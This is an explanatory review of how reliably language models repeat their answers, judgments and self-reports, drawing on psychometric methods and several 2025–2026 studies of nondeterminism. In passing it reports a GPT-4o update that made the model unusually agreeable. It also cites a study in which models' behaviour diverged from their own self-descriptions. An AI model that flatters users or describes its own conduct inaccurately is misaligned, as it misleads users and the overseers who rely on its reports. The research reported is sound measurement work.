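# Test-Retest Reliability of Language Model Judgments and Self-Reports

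## Reliability in psychology and how it applies to a language model

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same thing. Psychologists have estimated it for mental tests and questionnaires for over a century, because a tester can conclude little about the personality of someone who scores as an introvert on Monday and as an extravert on Friday. The same problem arises with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers treat a model's answers as measurements when they use it to grade other models' work, ask it what it prefers, give it personality questionnaires, or question it about its own behavior and feelings.

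Language models' answers vary more than their confident tone suggests. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 computer security questions to five models, ten times each. When asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the site's domain, but in another it answered emphatically that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or higher for quality, so a grader who saw only one would have had no reason to suspect that the model had also given a conflicting answer.

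Contradictions of this kind were a minority. The models answered between 90 and 97 percent of the questions consistently, by a fairly loose standard that required the ten answers to support one another more often than not. Consistency was lower in a stricter test described in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals. In 2025, the program gave the same true-or-false answer on all ten attempts for only 73 percent of the hypotheses, according to PsyPost's *artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*.

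### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. A fixed request therefore has an answer distribution, which gives the probability of each possible answer. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) emphasise in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that a single reply is one draw from that distribution.

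The temperature setting controls how random each pick is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before it converts them into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers "yes" with probability 0.70 and "no" with 0.30. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 0.84 to 0.16, and at temperature 2 it becomes 0.60 to 0.40. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token every time, so the model should always answer "yes".

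Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes its answers more consistent, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced updates to the model can still change them, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends retesting even at that setting. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the result of using temperature 0 "fixed randomness" and object that it hides how strongly the model favors an answer. A model that gives "yes" a 51% probability prints the same "yes" as a model that gives it 99%.

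### True score and error

Classical test theory starts from one equation. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that would emerge from an unlimited number of repetitions, and the error is whatever separates one particular score from that average. "True" here does not mean correct. A judge that overrates every essay by two points has a true score two points too high. Because the theory takes errors to be unrelated to true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the true-score share of the total:

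reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Reliability ranges from 0, where all the variation in scores is error, to 1, where all of it reflects real differences between the things measured.

The concept of a true score fits a language model better than it fits the people for whom psychologists devised it. A person's true score is somewhat hypothetical, because nobody can ask someone the same question a thousand times without the person getting bored and remembering earlier answers. A language model normally carries nothing over into a fresh conversation. For a numerical answer, its true score is the mean of the answer distribution for that request, which anyone can estimate closely by sending the request enough times.

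The reliability formula uses var(T), the variance of true scores, so it requires several things that differ from one another. In a psychological test, those things are people. When a language model serves as a judge, scoring or comparing the outputs of other models, they are the outputs. When researchers give one questionnaire to twenty-five models, they are the models. A single model answering a single question has an answer distribution but no reliability in this sense, because only one thing is being measured.

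### Four ways to estimate reliability

Since no one observes T directly, psychologists infer reliability from how scores agree with one another. They do this in four main ways.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores on the same test taken on two occasions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual benchmark for human questionnaires, and cites retest values of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality measure. Equivalent-forms reliability (or parallel-forms reliability) is the correlation between scores on two versions of a test that cover the same content with different questions.

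Internal consistency requires only one sitting. If the items of a questionnaire all reflect the same trait, people who score high on one item should tend to score high on the rest. Cronbach's alpha expresses this for a test of k items:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

When items rise and fall together, the variance of the total far exceeds the sum of the separate variances, and alpha approaches 1. Alpha equals the test's reliability only if every item reflects the trait equally strongly, among other conditions. McDonald's omega drops that requirement. It gives each item a loading, a number for how strongly the item follows the trait. With the trait's variance set to 1 and independent errors,

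ω = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, prefers omega for AI benchmarks because a few hard items separate the strong models, while most items barely distinguish between models. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used omega less conventionally. They had a judge repeat the same judgment 100 times and treated the repeats as test items, so omega measured retest stability instead of internal consistency. To interpret an alpha or omega in this literature, readers need to know what was treated as an item.

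Rater reliability is the agreement between people, or models, who score the same material. Raw percentages mislead here. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers pass or fail in two separate runs, passes 90 each time, and gives 84 of the answers the same mark in both. Agreement of 84 percent sounds respectable. But two coins weighted to come up "pass" nine times in ten would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

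κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which in the example is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. The judge is barely more consistent than the coins. Kappa handles two sets of labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which has nothing but the Greek letter in common with Cronbach's, covers any number of raters or runs and tolerates missing scores:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

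The researcher chooses how much weight to give each disagreement, so on a five-point scale, ratings of 1 and 5 can count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

### The intraclass correlation and the error bar

The usual coefficient for repeated numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the between-item variance divided by the total variance. If a judge scores essays whose true scores have a variance of 4, with an error variance of 1, the ICC is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

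The standard error of measurement expresses the same error in the units of the scale. It is the square root of the error variance, which equals the standard deviation of the observed scores times √(1 − reliability). In the example it is 1 point, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of the judge's scores fall within one point of the essay's true score.

Averaging repeats shrinks the error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of n repeats, each with reliability ρ:

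ρₙ = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.8 and n = 4, this is 3.2/3.4 = 0.94. Calculating directly from the variances gives the same figure, since four repeats cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25, and 4/4.25 = 0.94. The standard error falls to half a point. These results assume that errors are independent across repeats.

Versions of the ICC differ in how they treat a shift that affects a whole run. If the judge's provider updates the model between two runs and every score in the second run rises by one point, the essays keep the same ranking, so the consistency version stays at 0.8. The absolute-agreement version counts the shift as unwanted variance (0.5 in this case) and drops to 4/5.5, or 0.73. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing both, along with the older one-way version, which does not model such a shift. If the three values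 are close, any systematic shift is negligible.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) applies these coefficients to three models, which each predicted the survey answers of 340 people ten times with an identical prompt. On one of the two survey items, the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. Krippendorff's alpha for GPT-5.4-mini on that item was also 0.60. These figures measure agreement between a model's own runs, so a model could reach 0.98 while mispredicting most respondents' answers.

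### Why the same error can give a high or a low coefficient

If the earlier judge, with an error variance of 1, scores essays of nearly equal quality, so that the between-item variance is 0.25 instead of 4, the ICC falls from 0.8 to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though the judge's standard error is still one point. Psychologists call this restriction of range. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, distinguishes absolute reliability, the size of the error, from relative reliability, the size of the error compared with the differences between the things measured. The ICC and other correlation-like coefficients measure relative reliability.

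Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found the effect in some of psychology's most dependable experiments. In the flanker task, a participant reports the direction of an arrow while neighbouring arrows point the same way or the opposite way. Students took the task twice, three weeks apart. Their response times had ICCs of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones, and standard errors of 24 and 32 milliseconds. Psychologists care about the difference between the two times, which had a smaller standard error, 15 milliseconds, but an ICC of only 0.40. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, so the task is very good at showing that people slow down but bad at ranking them by how much they do.

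This problem can be extreme in language models because their answers can be almost constant. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the top rating of 7 on all four items in all 210 trials of one condition. Cronbach's alpha is undefined for such data because its formula divides by the variance, which is zero. In the other condition, Claude's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.06 and an alpha of 0.64, while GPT-4o's varied about ten times as much and had a higher alpha, 0.86. Ranking the two models by alpha would therefore place Claude below GPT-4o, even though Claude's ratings varied less.

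The reliability coefficient can depend mostly on the material being scored, even when the judge makes mistakes. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, the form of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the answer key, which contained no errors. In a simulation, Zhu then held the judge's error rate at 4.72 percent and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, which moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A cut-off such as 0.7 for an acceptable judge therefore means little unless the spread of the scored material is reported with it. It is also useful to report the standard error of measurement for numerical scores and, for verdicts, the flip rate, which is the share of repeated verdicts that differ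 from the most common one.

### What error does to a correlation

Unreliable scores also weaken every correlation in which they take part. Spearman's attenuation formula gives the size of the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If two traits correlate at 0.6 and their measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38. Even if the traits were perfectly correlated, it would be only about 0.63. A weak correlation between what a model reports about itself and what it does may therefore mean that the two are weakly related, or that one of the measures was unreliable.

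Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates the true correlation. Hedge and colleagues did this for two tests of the ability to hold back a response, and the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90. They offer corrected values only as an illustration. The correction relies on estimated reliabilities, which can be quite inaccurate in small samples.

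### Several sources of error at once

Classical test theory puts all measurement error into a single term, E. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, splits E by source. A rating may depend on the wording of the instructions, the occasion and the rater, and the researcher estimates a separate variance for each source and for their combinations.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated data. Three models rate 120 written requests by learners of English for politeness and appropriateness, under four wordings of the same instructions, with five runs of each combination. The variances are as follows.

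| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between responses | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Some wordings give higher scores overall | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Some models give higher scores overall | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Wordings rank the responses differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Models rank the responses differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Effect of wording on overall level differs by model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
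| Particular wording-and-model pairs rank the responses differently | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run-to-run variation and remainder | 0.108 | 6.7% |

Most studies fix one model and one wording and repeat the run. Anything peculiar to that pair then recurs in every run and is counted as true-score variance. The reliability is (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) divided by the same sum plus 0.108, which is 0.93. A researcher who wants the ranking to hold for other acceptable wordings and models has to count those peculiarities as error, which lowers the coefficient to 1.089/1.475 = 0.74. If the absolute level of the scores also matters, differences in overall severity count as error too, and the coefficient drops to 0.67. Averaging five runs raises the 0.74 to just 0.78, because extra runs reduce only the variance in the last row of the table.

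Because Kishore chose the variances, the percentages do not describe any actual model. The arithmetic still applies to real models, so a reliability coefficient has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies which changes of circumstance count as error. Estimating the variances from real data is harder. With only three models and four wordings, the confidence intervals for the overall effects of model and wording were very wide.

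### Three ways of asking again

For a language model, changes of circumstance fall into three categories. One is the exact repeat, in which the same request is sent again, character for character, in a fresh conversation. This corresponds to the psychologist's retest, but *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* attributes the error to random sampling, computer arithmetic and silent model updates rather than mood and fatigue. Exact repeats show the distribution of answers to one wording but not how much the answers depend on that wording, a limit that Zhu stresses for model judges in particular.

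An equivalent form is a request with the same meaning but different wording, option order, format or language. It corresponds to a parallel test in psychology. Kishore suggests having two experts confirm that the meaning is the same before anyone collects data. Kishore treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion to the marking instructions as a different instrument, so a change in scores is not evidence of unreliability.

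A question can be repeated within a conversation, while the model's earlier answer is still in its input. The nearest parallel in psychology is a retest given so soon that the subject remembers every earlier reply, which testers try to avoid. The model may copy its earlier answer or treat the repetition as a sign that the answer was wrong. In either case the errors are no longer independent, so neither the Spearman-Brown formula nor the usual interpretation of an ICC applies. Earlier conversation can also affect an answer when it does not contain the same question. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that recurred across 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model and found that some received different answers after different histories. This was generally more common in conversations that kept to a single topic.

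### Reliability and validity

Validity is whether a test measures what its users say it measures. Poor reliability limits validity, as the attenuation formula describes, but good reliability does not guarantee it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports results from a self-report questionnaire designed for language models. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.93 for the boldness scale to 0.97 for the deference scale, and scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. Few human questionnaires are this reliable. The models' behaviour nevertheless diverged from their self-descriptions. The scales reliably measure how each model describes itself, but repeating the test would not show a researcher that the deference score fails to measure how deferentially a model acts.

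## Sending the identical request again

People who take a psychological test twice remember part of the first sitting and have changed somewhat by the second. Psychologists usually use these facts to explain why answers differ. They do not apply to a language model that answers an identical request differently in a fresh conversation, because it has no memory of the first request and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same until the provider replaces them.

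A model's answer distribution can be stable even when its single answers are unreliable. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. Two exact repeats give the same answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and ten repeats all agree less than 3 percent of the time. But a researcher who sends the request 1,000 times will get "yes" in about 70 percent of the replies, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and will get nearly the same percentage next week if nobody has changed the model.

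The reliability formula gives the same result when the things measured are models. Suppose many models' probabilities of answering "yes" have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the true scores is then 0.04, and the total variance of single yes-or-no answers is 0.25, so one answer per model has a reliability of 0.16. By the Spearman-Brown formula, each model's share of "yes" answers in 100 repeats has a reliability of 0.95.

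### Which uses need a stable single answer

If a chatbot's answers on whether two medicines are safe to combine split consistently 70 to 30, someone who asks once still gets only one answer, which may be the less common one. The same problem arises when a single verdict from a model judge decides whether an answer passes. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* that a company can face legal claims if its customer service gives different answers to identical questions.

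Claims about what a model is generally like concern the distribution of its answers, such as how often it is right or which of two options it favours. Pinhanez and colleagues found that a model's overall score can be stable even when its answers to individual questions vary. They ran a multiple-choice test of general knowledge ten times on each of several open models. At temperature 1, Llama-3-8B scored 42.8 percent on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across the ten runs. But it gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs for just 11 percent of the questions. The total barely changes because chance gains on some questions offset chance losses on others. If a model had a 43 percent chance of answering each of 5,000 questions correctly, its total score would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

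The three larger models in the study, with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters, answered 87 to 99 percent of the questions consistently, depending on the model and the temperature. However, Llama-3.3-70B at temperature 1 gave consistent but wrong answers to 16 percent of the questions.

Comparisons between groups of answers can also hold when individual answers are unreliable. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* covers the survey simulations where GPT-5.4-mini's runs agreed only moderately. It examined 24 effects of changing the prompt on how closely the models' predictions matched the overall distribution of human answers. All 24 effects kept their direction when the researchers either averaged over single runs or pooled all ten, instead of using each respondent's most common predicted answer.

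The distribution of a model's repeated answers describes that model, not a population of people, so sending a request 500 times does not simulate 500 respondents. *CogGym* (2026) compared repeated answers at temperature 1 with those of human participants and found that GPT-5.2's answers varied 72 percent as much as the humans' and Claude Opus's only 10 percent as much.

Some safety questions concern rare replies. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a thousand requests, there is a 99 percent chance that ten repeats will not produce one, and all ten replies may agree perfectly.

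### Variation from sampling

The most familiar source of variation is the random choice of each token. The amount of variation depends on the temperature and on how strongly the model favours one answer. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to name the best album and gave only two different answers across all the repeats. *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90 percent of the answers at temperature 0.8 and 82 percent at temperature 2.0, so the chance that two repeats agree fell from 0.82 to 0.70.

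Setting the temperature to 0 should remove this source of variation, but some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not accept the setting (*M-GATE*, 2026). Others accept it but ignore it. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), states that setting the temperature will cause no error but "will also have no effect". In a test with two identical requests at a nominal temperature of 0, DeepSeek's R1 reached the same correct answer both times but worded its derivations differently.

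Temperature 0 can also make a measurement worse. *GYROval* (2026) cites a warning from Evan Miller, who has written on the statistics of model evaluations, that this setting may turn variance that repetition can reduce into variance that it cannot. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. These chances have a variance of 1/12, and a researcher can estimate them closely by sampling each question many times. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which raises the variance to 1/4, and repetition cannot lower it. The average can shift as well. If the frequency of each chance is instead proportional to its size, the model's expected score rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature 0.

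### Rounding, batches and temperature 0

Answers at temperature 0 can differ even where the setting works. Anthropic's documentation, which *GYROval* quotes, warns that "results will not be fully deterministic". The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230 and rounds 1,234 back to 1,230. Adding a second 4 gives 1,230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

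*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, shows that the unpredictable timing of a graphics chip's parallel units is mostly not why the order varies, contrary to what many engineers assumed. A graphics chip that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times produces exactly the same digits each time, and computing a language model's next token normally includes no step whose result depends on which unit finishes first.

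The variation comes from other users' requests. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together as a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides the long sums inside the model among the chip's processing units in a way that suits the batch. Each unit can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some units idle, so the software may split a sum into parts and add the parts afterwards. This changes the order of addition and therefore the last digits of the result. These small differences pass through the model's layers into the scores for the next token. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the differences can change which one scores higher, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

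An operation is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention so that each always adds in the same order. For attention, for instance, it fixed the size of the parts a sum is split into, not their number, so a sum over 1,000 positions always splits into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

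To test the remedy, the company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0. With ordinary software, the model produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, these operations raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Within two weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a program for running models on servers, had adopted them.

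The 80 texts can differ in wording without contradicting each other, and both birthplaces are correct. Comparing answers word for word therefore overstates unreliability if only the content matters. Total test scores vary even less. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a 1,540-question memory test on GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, in which the best and worst totals differed by 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. More than 13 individual answers may have changed, because gains and losses cancel in a total.

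### When small numerical differences matter

Rounding affects some token probabilities far more than others. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of chip, mixing each test question with other questions in batches of 2 to 16. They repeated each configuration 50 times and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 points. The large variations occurred at probabilities of about 0.2 to 0.8, while probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was the same for every model and chip, and the variations grew with batch size.

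The explanation lies in the softmax, the formula that turns token scores into probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that the scores themselves fluctuated by similar amounts at all probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of one of them depends on the difference d between their scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a change of 0.1 in d moves a probability of 0.5 by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1 percentage points.

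At temperature 0, even a shift of several points changes the answer only if it reverses the order of the top two tokens. *M-GATE* describes the variation that remains at temperature 0 as limited to items where two options are nearly tied. Reasoning models vary most because their long answers have many more chances for a near-tie, and one early change can alter everything after it.

Fu and colleagues argue that rounding also matters at higher temperatures, where any shift in probability changes how likely an answer is to be sampled. For short answers, the effect is small compared with that of sampling. If the 0.7 in the opening example drifts between 0.68 and 0.72, the chance that two answers agree stays between 0.56 and 0.60. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, also judge that sampling adds far more randomness than rounding does.

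### Changes behind a fixed name

Sampling and rounding make answers vary, but the distribution they come from stays the same. A provider can change that distribution by altering the model or the software around it, and may do so without changing the model name that users type. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it unusually agreeable, then withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held.

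Chauvin and colleagues measured how common such changes are by monitoring 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate from request to request, so they compared averages over successive 24-hour windows and flagged only large, abrupt shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of them affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and no provider confirmed the details of a change.

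Providers also vary the configuration behind a model name from moment to moment. OpenAI labels some replies with a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 requests with the same prompt and settings to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. They received between 37 and 223 different fingerprints from each name, including dated versions that users treat as frozen. Fingerprints identify only the configuration, so this result does not show that the answers changed too.

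### Zhu and Zhang's audit

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested how much of this instability remains when a researcher does everything properly. They had planned to study whether a model can tell from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer will be right. Before starting, they set thresholds the model had to meet to serve as a measuring instrument. The model failed this test in both campaigns, and they never ran the planned study.

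In the first campaign, GPT-4o-mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 problems. Zhu and Zhang then gave a second model, Qwen3.7-plus at temperature 0, the first 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a solution, and it replied with one of two labels, meaning correct or incorrect. They computed a probability of correctness from the model's token probabilities for the labels. In an earlier version, swapping the meanings of the labels had tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions, so they asked each question with the labels both ways and averaged the results.

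They repeated a tenth of these measurements within the same session and compared the order of the four solutions by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They required a median of at least 0.90, but the median across 31 groups of four solutions was 0.400, and 29 of the groups fell below the threshold. The requirement was strict because swapping two adjacent solutions among four lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.8.

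The probabilities were very stable, with a median change between repeats of 0.0067, well inside the permitted 0.03. But the order of the solutions was unstable because many of their probabilities were almost identical. In about 84 percent of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect, and in the median group the two closest probabilities differed by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Noise of less than one percentage point is enough to reorder solutions that close together. This is an extreme case of restriction of range, and more data would not have fixed it. In a simulation with up to 500 samples per measurement, the equivalent of 748,000 requests, the median correlation rose only to 0.57, and none of the 500 simulated studies met the threshold.

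For the second campaign, Zhu and Zhang used the model as a judge that ranked ten candidate solutions from best to worst. At least 24 hours after the first run, they sent 100 of the requests again, byte for byte, and required 99 percent of the rankings to be unchanged, but only 78 of the 100 were. All 100 replies arrived in a valid format, and the information the provider returned with them had not changed, so a check of the technical records would have found nothing wrong.

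A complete ranking is hard to reproduce because ten candidates form 45 pairs, and reversing any one pair changes the ranking. Across the 100 repeats, 98.6 percent of pairs kept their order. If each pair had changed independently, only about 53 percent of the rankings would have stayed the same. In fact 78 percent did, because the changes were concentrated in a few rankings. Half of the 22 altered rankings differed by one swap of neighbours. Whether the judge counts as unreliable depends on how much of the ranking the researcher uses, because the first choice changed in 5 percent of repeats and the full order changed in 22 percent.

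Zhu and Zhang first thought something had changed the judgments overnight. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement between complete rankings was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 between days, so the judge was about as inconsistent within a day as between days. Over five more days, these medians were 0.815 and 0.810. One of those days was less stable, with a median of 0.78, and nothing in the records had indicated beforehand that it would be.

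The two researchers sent the same 100 requests to other providers and got similar results. They also tried an open model on a server with batch-invariant software.

| Where the model ran | Median share of identical rankings |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.9% |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | 85.0% |
| Alibaba (Qwen3.7-plus) | 77.5% |
| Mistral | 74.0% |
| Own server, no other traffic | 98.7% |
| Own server, eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

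None of the four providers was measurably less consistent between days than within a day. Fingerprints did not predict consistency. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant while its rankings changed, and OpenAI's rankings agreed no better when the fingerprints matched (0.854) than when they differed (0.884).

The results from the private server complicate Thinking Machines Lab's account, because disagreement rose more than eightfold under load even though batch-invariant software should make other traffic irrelevant. The figures in the table leave out malformed rankings, and counting those as disagreements lowers the figures to 92.8 and 83.0 percent. Zhu and Zhang conclude that such software needs testing under realistic load. They decline to attribute the instability at the commercial providers to batching, since one model on one server can show only that load can produce an effect of that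 size.

The percentages should not be generalized to all model judges. The study used only synthetic arithmetic and one style of prompt, and the researchers' choice of problems produced the first campaign's near-ties. A judge that compares clearly different answers may be far steadier. When the researchers built sets of one correct solution and nine with known errors, the judge usually ranked the correct one above a flawed one. Its success depended on the type of error, and for four of the five types, larger errors were no easier to detect. The dependence on near-ties does generalize, as does the finding that a correct technical record is no evidence of a repeatable judgment. A pilot with about 2 percent of the study's requests would have shown that neither threshold could be met.

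Repeating the request helps more with the judge's rankings than with the first campaign's near-ties. In a simulation based on the observed changes, Zhu and Zhang merged five rankings into one by adding up each candidate's positions. Two such merged rankings were identical 98 percent of the time.

### Ten weeks of daily questions

Chatbot users rarely need ten arithmetic solutions ranked, so it is also useful to test everyday questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

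Consistency was one of Full Fact's five criteria. It required materially the same answer over time and across different ways of asking, so it combines exact repeats with rewording. It also allows harmless variation in phrasing, which a comparison of texts or complete rankings does not. The models were accurate and dependable on many questions. Full Fact found "a handful" of clear consistency failures, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. Outdated information presented as current was a more prominent problem, and a model can repeat the same outdated figure every time.

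A handful of failures is not enough to calculate a flip rate when the total number of answers is unstated. The causes are also harder to separate than in a laboratory test, because a chatbot that searches the web may read different pages on Sunday and Monday, and so receive different input for the same question. Companies dispute whether such tests represent their products. After Full Fact published a separate study in August 2026, Google objected that the charity had accessed outdated Gemini models through a developer channel that most people do not use.

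## Changing the wording, order, format or language

Two equally suitable wordings of a question may produce different average answers, however precisely a researcher estimates the average for one of them. Researchers test for this with equivalent forms.

### When do two prompts ask the same question?

A different answer is evidence of unreliability only if the question has stayed the same, which is often debatable. Few synonyms are exact. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel models' ideas are, asks for a description of an alien creature. Mistral Large 4's replies had a mean score of 5.16 with the original prompt and 7.67 when the prompt mentioned a living being that "evolved" on its planet. The new word may have been a hint, in which case the model responded sensibly to a slightly different request.

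Researchers check that their paraphrases keep the original meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to confirm that each paraphrase asked for the same information, and a second to confirm that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators then compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the questions were the same in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Automatic similarity scores are a weaker check. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded instructions for model judges had an average similarity score of 0.93 out of 1, but when people rated whether two versions required the same task, the average was only 76 out of 100.

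A paraphrase of a survey question also has to fit the answer options. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a question whose opening was incomplete without its options. Given only the opening, GPT-5.6-Sol misinterpreted it and produced five paraphrases that did not fit the original options. When it was also given the options, all five paraphrases kept the meaning.

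Reversed answer options are easier to defend as an equivalent form, because both versions contain the same information. One question in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) asks how much the respondent knows about the work of environmental health specialists. The options run from "A lot" to "Nothing at all" in one version and in reverse order in the other. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that option order also affects human respondents, but usually only modestly.

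Turning a rating scale into a forced choice is harder to defend, because it removes answers the respondent might have preferred. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether one business model was better than another, 20 times in each of three formats. The model almost always answered "No" when it had to choose yes or no, but leaned towards "Yes" on a five-point scale and when it gave a probability. The format mattered less in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), where GPT-5.4 played characters who had to manage their emotions. The characters' personalities predicted their strategies in much the same way whether the model chose one strategy or rated all three.

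Even a faithful translation may carry different associations. Psychologists ask whether a translated questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in both languages. Without measurement invariance, a difference in scores between languages may come from the translation.

### Scatter and shift

Changing the wording can scatter answers at random or shift them in one direction. Averaging over many questions largely cancels random scatter, as it does the variation between exact repeats, but it does not remove a shift. *AlienBench* shows a possible shift for Mistral Large 4, whose mean score was 0.11 to 2.81 points higher under each of the five rewordings than under the original. A shift can leave the ranking of models unchanged if all their scores move by similar amounts.

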